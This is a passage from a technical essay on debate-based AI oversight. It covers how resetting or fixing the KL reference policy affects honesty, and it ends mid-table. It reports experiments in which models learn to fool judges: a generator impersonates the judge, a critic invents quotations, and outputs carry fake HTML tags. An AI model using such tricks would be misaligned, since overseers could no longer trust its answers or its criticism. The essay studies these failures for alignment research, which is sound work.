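The false answer usually has a negative average payoff, which supports the hope that debate favors true answers. The exception may reflect an advantage for the first speaker. But the study used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so differences between the stories could also explain it.

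These averages don't show whether the errors are predictable, which matters more for training. If a judge reversed its verdict at random in 20% of debates, the average payoff from lying would move 40% closer to zero but stay negative, so replacement would still remove lying, only more slowly. If the judge was instead always wrong on the same 20% of questions, lying would win on all of them.

A good critic can reduce the number of such questions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Debate improved the judge's classification score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in one of the three successful pairings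 was only 7 points. In the successful pairings, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and none of the models had trained against the judge.

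### Does training favor honest answers?

Training can change these numbers because it rewards debaters for finding the judge's errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training debaters this way could make judges more accurate. But the debaters had to argue for an assigned side, which was wrong half the time, so the result shows that better arguments can help a judge but doesn't show that a debater free to choose its answer would learn to choose the true one.

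Some evidence suggests that honesty has an advantage before training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their own beliefs. If this held during training, the deviation gain would usually be zero. But a model's belief can be false, and an advantage that holds on average may not hold in every case.

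A judge's errors can have large effects when a single player is trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to produce adversarial outputs, meaning text that earns high scores by exploiting the judges' weaknesses. These outputs also scored well with a stronger judge and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, which suggests that such errors are systematic.

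Kenton and colleagues found the same in their runs on mathematics problems without a critic. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. Training on a fifth of the data made reward hacking happen faster. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on many questions, whereas each question may need different mathematics. If so, a model could learn to fool the judge from relatively few examples.

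Adding a critic stopped the impersonation and left the judge about as accurate as before, so in this experiment debate greatly reduced what the generator could gain by misleading the judge. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse the generator of misreading the problem. The judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply made the judge more accurate and brought the generator's accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

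In another test, the critic earned a reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as determined by known answers. The critic could learn to recognize correct solutions when rewarded for that directly, but it made slow progress in persuading the judge. The judge may have been too noisy or too reluctant to change its verdict.

The bound adds the deviation gains of both players, so a critic that gains from dishonesty weakens the guarantee for the generator too. In practice the generator may stay honest anyway, as it largely did here. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a concurrent experiment, where the generator's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A developer who will deploy only the generator might accept a dishonest critic as long as the generator keeps improving, but could not if they also rely on the model's criticism of other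 systems.

All this evidence on debate training comes from tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges of subjective tasks will find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

### Does a fixed reference only hide a bad judge?

Keeping the first reference doesn't make the judge more accurate. In the running example, lying still earns 0.05, and the penalty only limits how often the debater lies. A developer who saw lying at only 1.28% might conclude that the judge was sound. A later model might then find more profitable lies, and the same penalty would no longer keep lying rare. On this view, the developer should repair the judge, and replacing the reference at least makes the fault obvious.

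But the fault becomes obvious only to someone who can recognize the lies. If the questions have known answers, the fault can be found without replacement. With a fixed reference, about 6,500 answers are enough to distinguish 1.28% lying from 1%, and the formula for the regularized equilibrium then gives d. If nobody can check the answers, a run with replacement may look like a success, because exploitability falls as lying spreads. A fixed reference limits the damage in those cases, though it doesn't remove the fault.

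The objection is stronger when it concerns what the reference doesn't know. The KL penalty restrains new insights as much as new lies. If the reference gives a correct answer only 1% of the time and that answer earns 0.05 more than the alternatives, the penalty holds it to 1.28% as well. Developers want oversight games for questions that current models can't answer reliably, and on those questions a fixed reference may preserve its errors more than its honesty.

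### When the reference is dishonest

If the judge reliably punishes lies, replacement corrects a dishonest reference. In the previous section's example, twenty replacements cut lying from 90% to 5.7%, whereas a fixed reference would have left it at 88%.

Kenton and colleagues produced something like a dishonest starting point by prompting models to mislead. Generators learned to ignore these prompts, but critics did not always do so. With the weakened judge, a critic prompted to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them. Training thus corrected dishonesty only where it was a losing strategy. These runs tested the incentives without replacing a reference, and Kenton and colleagues consider a misleading prompt a milder test than learned misbehavior.

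Real judges will be right about some questions and wrong about others. The digit experiment gives a simple case. Suppose that lying wins on 11.1% of images and loses on the rest, that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and that the model can tell which images are which. With η = 1, replacement changes the overall rate of lying as follows:

| Replacements | First reference lies 1% | First reference lies 50% |
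|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 15% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 12% |
| Limit | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Both columns end at the share of images on which the judge rewards a lie. In the long run, replacement improves on the first reference only if that reference lies on a larger share of images than this. For the honest reference, the first round helps because it removes lies on the images that the judge gets right. By the third round, new lies on the other images outweigh that benefit. A developer would do best to stop after one round, but finding that point requires questions for which someone other than the judge can identify the honest answers.

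## What happens when language-model training replaces its reference

In the small games of the last two sections, every round runs until play settles. Developers who train large language models also replace the reference, but they do it to get training moving again when progress stalls or the model's divergence from its reference suddenly jumps. Papers in this area call this step a reference reset. The main studies train a single model against a fixed reward and measure how well it performs its tasks. We can learn a good deal from them about how replacement works in practice, but much less about what it does to honesty in a debate.

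### Current practice

In training from human preferences, the reference is usually the model that training started from. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls this choice nearly universal, with InstructGPT and Claude as examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same default but adds that an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself can be used instead.

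Practice varies more in training for reasoning, where a program or another model checks the answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 among the models whose training resets the reference periodically. It also lists Kimi K1.5 and K2, whose loss contains the penalty implicitly. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, among others, have dropped the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). All of these recipes date from 2024 or 2025.

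The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the usual reason for resetting the reference. Training on checkable problems tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference grows until it outweighs the reward. Setting the reference to the current model brings the divergence back to zero, so the model can move again under the same penalty strength.

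### NVIDIA's prolonged training

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA describe the procedure in detail in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. Automatic checks scored the answers. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours.

The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Each reset replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer, clearing the information it had carried over from earlier steps. Training became unstable toward the end of the first run. When the team extended that run without a reset, the model's score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores kept improving.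 The team also used resets when progress stopped while the divergence from the reference spiked.

The final model improved on the original by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model put even easy answers in the wrong format. The results don't show how much the new reference contributed, because every reset also restarted the optimizer, and later runs changed the training data, the reward and the number of answers sampled per problem.

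The penalty was very weak, with η = 0.0001. The formula for the regularized equilibrium implies that an answer the reference gives 1% of the time needs a reward only 0.0005 higher than the alternative's to become more common. This calculation is rough because the training method rescales rewards. Still, a penalty this weak should hardly limit what the model can eventually learn, and it would do little to preserve a reference's honesty even before the first reset. The stall therefore probably had more to do with how training reaches its solution than with what that solution is.

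### How a fixed reference can stall training

Huang and colleagues show how training can get stuck before it reaches the best answer. Their theory concerns coverage, which is how readily a model produces the highest-reward answers. Ordinary policy-gradient training is slow to reinforce rare answers, so a common, fairly good answer can gain probability relative to a rarer, better one. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 10%, a good one earns 0.9 and has 45%, and a bad one earns 0 and has 45%. The update then raises the good answer's score 3.6 times as fast as the best answer's.

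In one constructed case, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet training makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. Training eventually recovers, but only after exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty must be weak for the final policy to be nearly optimal, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best answer has almost disappeared.

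Resets allow a stronger penalty, because each round has to make only a small improvement. If every round is solved exactly, then after t rounds the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

η · log(C) / t,

where C is the average number of samples that the starting model needs to produce a best answer. With C = 6 and η = 1, 18 rounds bring the shortfall below 0.1. However, "best" here means best according to the reward. If the judge gives its highest reward to a lie, the theorem guarantees progress toward the lie.

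### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

In the ideal case, resetting the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty. K rounds at penalty strength η lead to the same policy as training against one fixed reference at strength η/K, as in the two-answer debate game. Ackermann and colleagues derive this equivalence for language models and show that real training departs from it.

Their main experiments use the TL;DR task, in which a model summarizes Reddit posts. A large reward model, the gold model, stands in for what people want. The researchers trained a separate proxy reward model on the gold model's judgments of 278,496 pairs of summaries, then trained the language model using only the proxy. If the proxy's reward rises while the gold model's doesn't, the language model is exploiting errors in the proxy. The researchers reset the reference every 200 steps. They tuned the penalty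 strength separately for each method. The next table shows how often the gold model preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped in three of the four cases, and the smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them.

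Two further comparisons test the equivalence more directly. The first compares a fixed reference at η = 0.06 with resets at η = 0.3, a penalty five times as strong. After five resets, the two runs had about the same reward from the proxy, as the equivalence predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher reward from the gold model. The second keeps the original reference and divides the penalty strength by the round number, giving η, η/2, η/3 and so on. This schedule would match resets exactly if every round converged. With Pythia 1B, it did better than a constant penalty but not as well as resets.

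The researchers explain this by the shape of the reward. A model that exploits an error in the proxy often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change to its parameters would greatly reduce the reward. After each reset the gradient spikes, then shrinks once the reward levels off, and training settles in a flatter region. In the experiments, the proxy's judgments also matched the gold model's more closely as training settled there. The next round starts where the proxy is more accurate, and the new reference keeps the model near that region, which a weakening penalty toward the original model doesn't do.

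Longer rounds generally gave better results, which fits this account, but 400-step rounds took too much compute to use throughout. Huang and colleagues also recommend solving each round well, and note that developers often take only one to four gradient steps before starting the next round.

The explanation has gaps. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It also covers only errors that appear as sharp peaks, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a flat region can be wrong too. A judge that consistently accepted a certain kind of lie could create such a region, and resets would not protect against it.

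The advantage of resets also shrinks on a second task, AlpacaFarm, where models follow general instructions and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplies the preferences and judges the results. These are the win rates against reference answers for Qwen 2.5 models:

| Model | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

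In two more runs of the whole procedure with the 1.5B model, the fixed reference scored 25.1% against 22.3% for resets in one, and 38.5% against 42.4% in the other. Resets therefore trailed the fixed reference in three of five comparisons. The paper's own method, which penalizes large gradients directly and uses no reference, beat both in four of the five.

The equivalence still holds for rounds solved exactly. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the errors of unfinished rounds as drift from the ideal path. This drift had visible effects in the TL;DR runs, where two models with about the same proxy reward wrote summaries of different quality. The rates of lying calculated in the previous section could therefore be too high or too low for a real model. The TL;DR result is encouraging because resets led to less exploitation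 of the proxy than an equally permissive fixed penalty did, but five resets are few compared with the roughly 160 that DeepNash used.

### What a reset does to the penalty

Resetting the reference also changes the penalty's purpose. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on training runs on small clusters, describes a failure called reference drift. The reward keeps rising and the divergence from the reference grows without limit, while scores on held-out questions fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. One possible remedy is to refresh the reference about every 100 steps, but Verma warns that this is safe only if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference. If the reference is meant to keep the model close to the base model's abilities, refreshing it weakens that constraint, so Verma advises keeping the base model as the reference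 and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

The guide offers little evidence for the warning. Its catalog lists reference drift among the failures Verma observed, but the passage with the warning cites no run comparing a fixed reference with a refreshed one. The advice is also inconsistent, because the same chapter's summary recommends refreshing the reference and the catalog lists the absence of refreshing as a cause of drift.

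Immediately after a reset, the model's divergence from its reference is zero by definition, no matter how far the model has moved since training began. In the previous section's main example, ten replacements raise the rate of lying from 1% to 11%. On the choice between honesty and lying, the KL divergence in each round is at most 0.003, but the divergence from the original model reaches 0.17. A developer who logs only the divergence from the current reference would miss most of this change.

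### Staying close without a penalty

An anchor would matter less if reinforcement learning stayed near its starting model without one. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated, forgets less. Other experiments show that a penalty can still make a large difference.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports training agents on long interactive tasks with and without a KL penalty. The two runs learned almost identically for about 70 steps. After that, the agent without the penalty lost variety in its outputs and its score stopped rising, while the other agent kept improving until training ended at step 90. The agent without the penalty scored 7.0 points lower on the final test, but each setting was run only once.

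The results most relevant to oversight come from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer or from a 1.5B judge model that was given the correct solution. The table gives the models' true accuracy.

| Reward and model | Before training | No penalty | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
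| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered accuracy or made almost no difference. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability when trained without a penalty. Models trained this way learned to fool the judge, for example by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. A penalty toward the starting model prevented this collapse. The comparison did not include resets, so it does not show whether a moving reference would have protected the model as well.

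Staying close to the starting model is also a weak guarantee of honesty, because the total divergence doesn't show which behavior has changed. Verma suggests, as a starting point for monitoring, treating a divergence of about 0.5 as a sign that the policy has drifted too far. If all of that divergence came from the choice between honesty and lying, a model that began by lying 1% of the time could lie 22% of the time before reaching the limit.

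### What carries over to oversight games

Training one model against a fixed reward is simpler than a game because the value of an answer does not depend on an opponent. If each round is solved exactly, repeatedly resetting the reference to the current policy leads to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Among policies that earn the maximum reward, this one diverges least from the starting model.

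Neither property holds in general for games. In the earlier example with a critic, replacing the reference raised the rate of lying from 10% to 14%, although lying and honesty tied at equilibrium. Single-model results can therefore make replacing the reference look safer for honesty than it would be in a debate.

The way a judge's errors compound carries over more directly, because when a fixed reward favors a lie, each round raises the odds of lying by the same factor. In a debate, the critic may also learn to expose the lie or to mislead the judge, and Kenton and colleagues observed both in their experiments.

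For rounds that aren't solved exactly, Huang and colleagues prove a result similar to the earlier section's lower bound on honesty. If each round comes close enough to its ideal solution, then on most prompts the model keeps giving best-rewarded answers at least half as often as the starting model did. This protects honesty when the judge always rewards honest answers most. But each round must be solved very accurately. For a model that starts out 99% honest on every prompt, each of five rounds must come within a KL divergence of 0.00024 of its ideal solution. With 160 rounds, the limit is about 0.0000001. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward. In a game, an error in the opponent's policy changes the payoffs too, so the result would need a new proof.

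Some of the practical benefits of resets may carry over to debate training. A debater trained by policy gradients can lose a good but rare argument, just as a single model loses a rare correct answer, and a strong penalty with a moving reference could help it keep that argument. It is less certain that resets would also steer a debater away from the judge's errors, because the opponent's arguments change what the judge sees. A region where the judge is accurate in one round may not stay accurate in the next.

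Neither Ackermann and colleagues nor *Scaling Up RL* tested models for truthfulness, deception or sycophancy before and after a reset. They measured the quality of summaries and answers, accuracy in mathematics, and scores on reasoning, coding and instruction-following tasks. A model could improve on all of these while becoming less honest in situations the tests don't cover.

A developer could easily check the compounding prediction by saving the model at each reset and asking every saved version the same questions with known answers. If the reward favors lying by a constant amount and each round is solved well, the log-odds of lying should rise by the same amount each time. In the running example, the model would lie on about 10 of 1,000 questions at the start and 110 after ten resets. If the number stayed near 10, that would suggest either that the reward doesn't favor lying on those questions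 or that real training avoids some of the judge's errors, as it seems to have done with the summaries.

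## Training designs that try to keep both exact play and honesty

Training can produce both exact play and honesty only if the training game has an honest equilibrium strategy. The two-answer debate game has no honest equilibrium when lying against an honest opponent earns a positive amount d. This conflict comes from the payoffs, so no learning rule or reference policy can remove it.

Exact play and honesty conflict only when lying has a higher payoff, but the developer usually won't know which questions reward lying. A good design would therefore reach full honesty wherever honesty does at least as well as lying, and limit the damage where the judge rewards a lie.

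Unless stated otherwise, in the examples below the first reference assigns 1% probability to lying, η is 0.2, and d is either 0.05 or −0.05.

### A fixed reference with a second, moving pull

The simplest design never replaces the honest reference and adds a pull toward the latest policy for stability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, apply it to language models that compete to give the answer a judge prefers. With step size s, their update (INPO) is

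πₜ₊₁(a) = πₜ(a)^(1−sη) · μ(a)^(sη) · exp( s Q(a) ) / Z,

where Q(a) is the probability that the judge prefers answer a to one from the current policy. If s and η are both 0.2, each update gives the fixed reference a weight of 4% and the current policy a weight of 96%. According to Zhang and colleagues, staying near the current policy keeps training stable, while staying near the reference helps prevent reward hacking. Only the reference affects where training settles, as in magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet.

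A similar method, Nash-MD, comes from Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They mention staying close to "a known safe policy" as one reason to keep a reference. In Nash-MD, the reference also influences the opponent. The model competes against a mixture of itself and the reference, with probabilities proportional to πₜ(a)^(1−sη) · μ(a)^(sη). If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the KL divergence of the regularized equilibrium from the current policy is at most

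8 / ( η²(T + 1) )

after T updates. With η = 0.2, about 20,000 updates guarantee a divergence below 0.01. INPO has a guarantee of the same form, but its proof assumes that the policy's log-ratio to the reference stays bounded throughout training.

In the running example, both methods settle at 1.28% lying when lying increases reward and 0.78% when it reduces reward. More training doesn't remove either bias. The low rate in the first case also depends on d being small. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, the Diplomacy paper that introduced piKL, proves a general limit on drift from a fixed reference. Its first theorem implies that if rewards never exceed 1, the average policy's divergence from the reference ends up no greater than 1/η, which is 5 when η = 0.2. A model that went from lying 1% of the time to always lying would have a divergence of only 4.6,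 so the theorem alone doesn't rule out complete dishonesty.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show a small benefit from the fixed reference. They trained a model based on LLaMA-3-8B for three rounds, with another model judging which answers were better. Removing the pull toward the reference lowered the win rate from 42.6% to 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 37.8% to 36.5% on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers, and neither measures honesty.

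TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, comes closer to measuring honesty. The score rose from 53.4 before training to 64.9 after. However, a competing self-play method whose game has no penalty for departing from a fixed reference reached 63.0, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the reference.

Munos and colleagues varied the reference's weight in the opponent on a summarization task. In comparisons judged by a large language model, summaries from the model trained with a 12.5% weight beat those from pure self-play 59% of the time and those from a model trained only against the reference 84% of the time. They didn't tune the methods separately, and they present the results as an illustration, not a ranking. Still, the results suggest that giving the reference some weight in the opponent can help, and that too much hurts.

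### A reference kept for what it means

In Diplomacy, a moderate penalty toward a policy that imitates humans produced play that was both strong and human-like. The piKL paper also tested a much weaker penalty (η = 0.001). The resulting agent scored about 5% higher and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately than search without a penalty. In a pool of eight agents, it averaged 32.9% of the points, against 31.3% for the best agent without a penalty.

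Chess and Go gave similar results, although unlike Diplomacy they don't reward cooperation. Adding search to a model of strong amateur chess players raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, the accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With suitable settings, models using the same kind of search won more than 85% of their games against the original models. Strong human players also look ahead, so up to a point, search made the models both stronger and more human-like. This corresponds to the easy case in the debate game, where the payoffs favor the property that the reference protects.

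In the successor method, DiL-piKL, Bakhtin and colleagues draw each player's penalty strength η from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1 during planning, to represent a population in which some players stay closer to human habits than others. Their own agent then plays most turns with η = 0.0001. The human anchor stays fixed throughout training. In matches against a population of other agents, two versions of their agent averaged 29% and 28% of the points, compared with 15% for an agent that started from the human policy but trained without an anchor. The tournament with human players was less decisive, because the two versions averaged 27% and 26%, compared with 23% for an agent trained as a best response to imitated human play, and each figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

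Copying this arrangement directly would be a mistake in debate, because the deployed agent has almost no penalty for leaving the reference while the other players stay near it. If lying to an honest opponent earned 0.05, a debater with η = 0.0001 would lie nearly every time.

Reversing the strengths looks more promising, with a strong penalty toward the honest reference for the model that answers questions and a weak one for its critic. In the earlier game, where lying and honesty tie once the critic plays well, the penalized solution with η = 1 for both players has the debater lying 12.4% of the time, up from 10% under its reference. Lowering only the critic's η to 0.2 reduces this to 10.04%, because the critic almost stops making the mistake that favors lies. The weaker penalty also leaves the critic freer to mislead the judge, so this design suits a developer who doesn't depend on the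 critic's honesty.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies a meaningful reference to factual questions. Its game has two players, a generator and a discriminator. A random draw selects "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result. The generator then chooses one of a fixed set of answers, and the discriminator sees only that answer and guesses the draw. Both players receive 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

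In some exact equilibria of this game, the players agree on false answers. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. The generator could answer "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect, and the discriminator could label "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect. Both would then receive the highest possible payoff every time. To avoid such conventions, Jacob and colleagues penalize each player for departing from an initial policy. They get both initial policies from one language model, by asking it for an answer and by asking it whether a given answer is correct.

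They set both penalty strengths to 0.1 and ran 5,000 rounds of learning for each question, without changing the language model. The table compares the discriminator's accuracy after the game with the accuracy of each initial way of querying LLaMA models.

| Benchmark and model | Asking for an answer | Judging each answer | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science), 7B | 47.3% | 42.7% | 58.3% |
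| ARC-Challenge (science), 13B | 51.9% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE-High (reading), 13B | 47.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge), 7B | 30.4% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless choices), 13B | 60.2% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 33.4% | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 33.1% | 39.1% | 38.6% |

The gains were large on science and reading questions. On TruthfulQA, scored here by how closely an answer's wording matches known true and false answers, the game did not clearly improve on simply judging each answer. On HHH, the larger model did much worse after the game than by judging alone, but a weak penalty of 0.01 for the generator and a strong one of 1.0 for the discriminator raised its score to 70.6%. A reference therefore helps only to the extent that it contains the right information, and a poor reference for one player can cancel the benefit of a good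 one for the other.

The penalty doesn't make the false conventions impossible either. The regularized equilibrium is unique in a zero-sum game, but the consensus game isn't zero-sum. Suppose there is one true and one false answer, and both initial policies lean 60% toward the truthful convention. With penalty strengths of 0.1, the generator gives the true answer 99.5% of the time in one equilibrium when the draw is "correct", and only 1.1% of the time in another. Learning that starts from the initial policies reaches the truthful equilibrium. If the policies had leaned 60% toward the false convention, learning would have reached a false equilibrium with equally extreme probabilities. This calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows that the starting point can matter as much as the penalty in a cooperative game.

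### Shrinking the penalty on a fixed honest reference

A developer can also keep the honest reference and gradually reduce η to zero. As in the earlier tie example, play then approaches an exact equilibrium as close as possible to that reference, so the reference's honesty determines which of the tied equilibria play approaches.

Where the judge rewards a lie, the protection weakens as η falls. In the running example, lies outnumber honest answers once η is below about 0.011. Stopping early is safer, but the right stopping point depends on d, which the developer doesn't know.

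In a symmetric zero-sum game, the exploitability of the regularized equilibrium is at most η times the largest value of log( 1/μ(a) ). The equilibrium averages a payoff of zero against an identical opponent, so if some action a earned more than η log( 1/μ(a) ) against it, switching to that action would improve the player's result even after the penalty, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. For a reference that lies 1% of the time, the largest value is 4.6, so an η of about 0.002 is small enough to guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.01.

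Learning at such small penalty strengths is difficult because magnetic mirror descent's step size has to shrink along with the penalty, which makes it very slow. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) removes part of this slowdown. Each update first takes a trial step, then returns to the starting policy and takes the real step using payoffs against the trial policy. Anticipating the opponent's next move in this way damps the cycling, so the step size no longer has to shrink with η.

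Their second theorem shows that a small fixed penalty is enough to reach near-exact play. To bring the total gap below ε, where this gap adds up what each player could gain by deviating, they set

η = ε / ( 4 log N ),

where N is the number of possible answers. The number of updates then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. The theorem assumes a uniform reference and exact payoffs, but the uniform reference enters the proof only through a limit on the KL divergence. For an honest reference with full support, replacing log N by the largest value of log( 1/μ(a) ) gives the same result. This extension isn't in the paper.

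For two answers, a reference that lies 1% of the time, and a target gap of 0.01, the formula gives η = 0.00054. The extragradient method then halves the guaranteed bound on the distance to the regularized equilibrium about every 6,400 updates. Magnetic mirror descent would need more than two million updates per halving with the step size its theorem allows. Even a reference that lies once in a million answers needs an η only three times smaller.

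Noise remains a problem when training estimates payoffs from samples, because the guarantee of Zhou and colleagues then includes an error that more updates don't remove. For the KL divergence, this error is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by η. Reducing η from 0.2 to 0.00054 makes the error about 370 times larger, and parts of the corresponding bound on exploitability grow with 1/η². Replacing the reference policy avoids this by keeping η large in every round, although errors can then add up across rounds.

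In simulations with exact payoffs, the extragradient method had its largest advantage at η = 0.01, where the penalized game was closest to the original. Zhou and colleagues also used this method, which keeps its reference fixed, to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They compared it with a model trained by the method of Wang and colleagues, which replaces its reference. A judging model preferred the extragradient model's answers in 50.6% to 53.1% of comparisons, depending on the checkpoints. Keeping the reference fixed didn't put the model at a visible disadvantage, though the two methods also differ in other ways and the judge scored preference, not honesty.

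### Moving the reference inside a boundary

A developer could let the reference move but forbid it to go too far from the honest one. The analysis of this design applies the earlier formulas and doesn't come from a published method. Let μ₀ be the honest reference and c the largest permitted divergence. In every round, each player chooses the policy that maximizes its penalized payoff subject to

KL(π ‖ μ₀) ≤ c,

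and the solution becomes the next reference.

These rounds solve a restricted game, in which both players may use only policies inside the boundary. The set of permitted policies is convex (any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted), so the restricted game has an equilibrium. The inequality behind the convergence proofs still holds if π* is an equilibrium of the restricted game, so each replacement moves the references closer to every such equilibrium or leaves them where they are.

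The boundary must allow complete honesty, which has a divergence of 0.01 from a reference that is 99% honest, so c must be at least that large. In the running example with c = 0.041, if lying lowers the debater's payoff by 0.05, the debater becomes completely honest, with no remaining bias. If lying raises the payoff by 0.05, the rate of lying increases until the seventh round, when it reaches the boundary at 5% and stops rising.

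At that point no permitted opponent can gain anything against the debater, so exploitability in the restricted game is zero. An opponent that always lies is outside the boundary but still gains 0.0475, which makes exploitability in the full game nearly the whole value of the lie.

An extra penalty toward μ₀ can enforce the boundary. Training raises the strength of this penalty, λ, when the policy goes too far and lowers it when the policy has room to spare. In the example, λ settles at 0.03 when lying pays and at zero when it doesn't. The value of λ is informative in itself. In a symmetric game, a deviation to policy π can gain at most

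λ [ KL(π ‖ μ₀) − c ].

If λ ends at zero, play is exact in the full game despite the boundary. If λ stays positive, the judge is rewarding the model for moving further from the honest reference, and the developer should find out why.

Like a fixed penalty, the boundary limits how much training can raise rare correct answers as well as lies. If the first reference gives a correct answer 1% of the time, training with c = 0.041 can raise that to at most 5%, however much the judge prefers the answer. Raising it to 90% would require c = 3.8, which would also allow an equally rare lie to reach 90%.

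A limit on the average divergence across questions is weaker still. In the digit experiment, lying wins on 11.1% of images. If the model can recognize those images, an average limit of 0.041 would let it lie on about 16% of them, because it can use most of the permitted divergence there. A separate limit for each question would prevent the model from concentrating its divergence in this way. But in long answers, changes of wording also count toward the limit, so a new style could use up the divergence that the model needs for better content.

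### Testing each replacement

Before each replacement, the developer could test the candidate model's honesty by asking it questions with known answers, and keep the old reference if the candidate lies too often. Such a test can distinguish a lie from a discovery, which a measure of distance between policies can't do. This design and the numbers below are also worked out from the earlier formulas.

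The test should compare the candidate with a fixed standard, not with the previous reference. When lying earns 0.05, each replacement raises the odds of lying by 28%. A rule that rejected only increases of more than 30% in those odds would accept every replacement, so the model would end up lying almost all the time. A rule that rejected any candidate lying more than 2% of the time would accept two replacements and reject the third, leaving a reference that lies 1.64% of the time. If lying lowered the payoff, every candidate would pass and the model would approach complete honesty.

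Sampling error weakens such a rule. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and a candidate passes with 20 lies or fewer. A candidate that truly lies 2.5% of the time passes about 18% of the time. If the developer repeats the round with a new random seed after each failure, the chance that at least one of ten equally dishonest candidates passes is about 86%. Using fresh questions doesn't solve this, because each attempt is still another chance to pass by luck. The developer needs a stricter threshold or a larger test after each failure.

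The more serious problem is a test with the same blind spots as the judge. Suppose the first reference lies 1% of the time. The judge and the test both recognize nine tenths of these lies, and neither recognizes the rest. A recognized lie costs 0.05 and an unrecognized one earns 0.05, whatever the opponent does. Replacement then changes the model as follows:

| Replacements | Lies that the test recognizes | Lies that the test misses |
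|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
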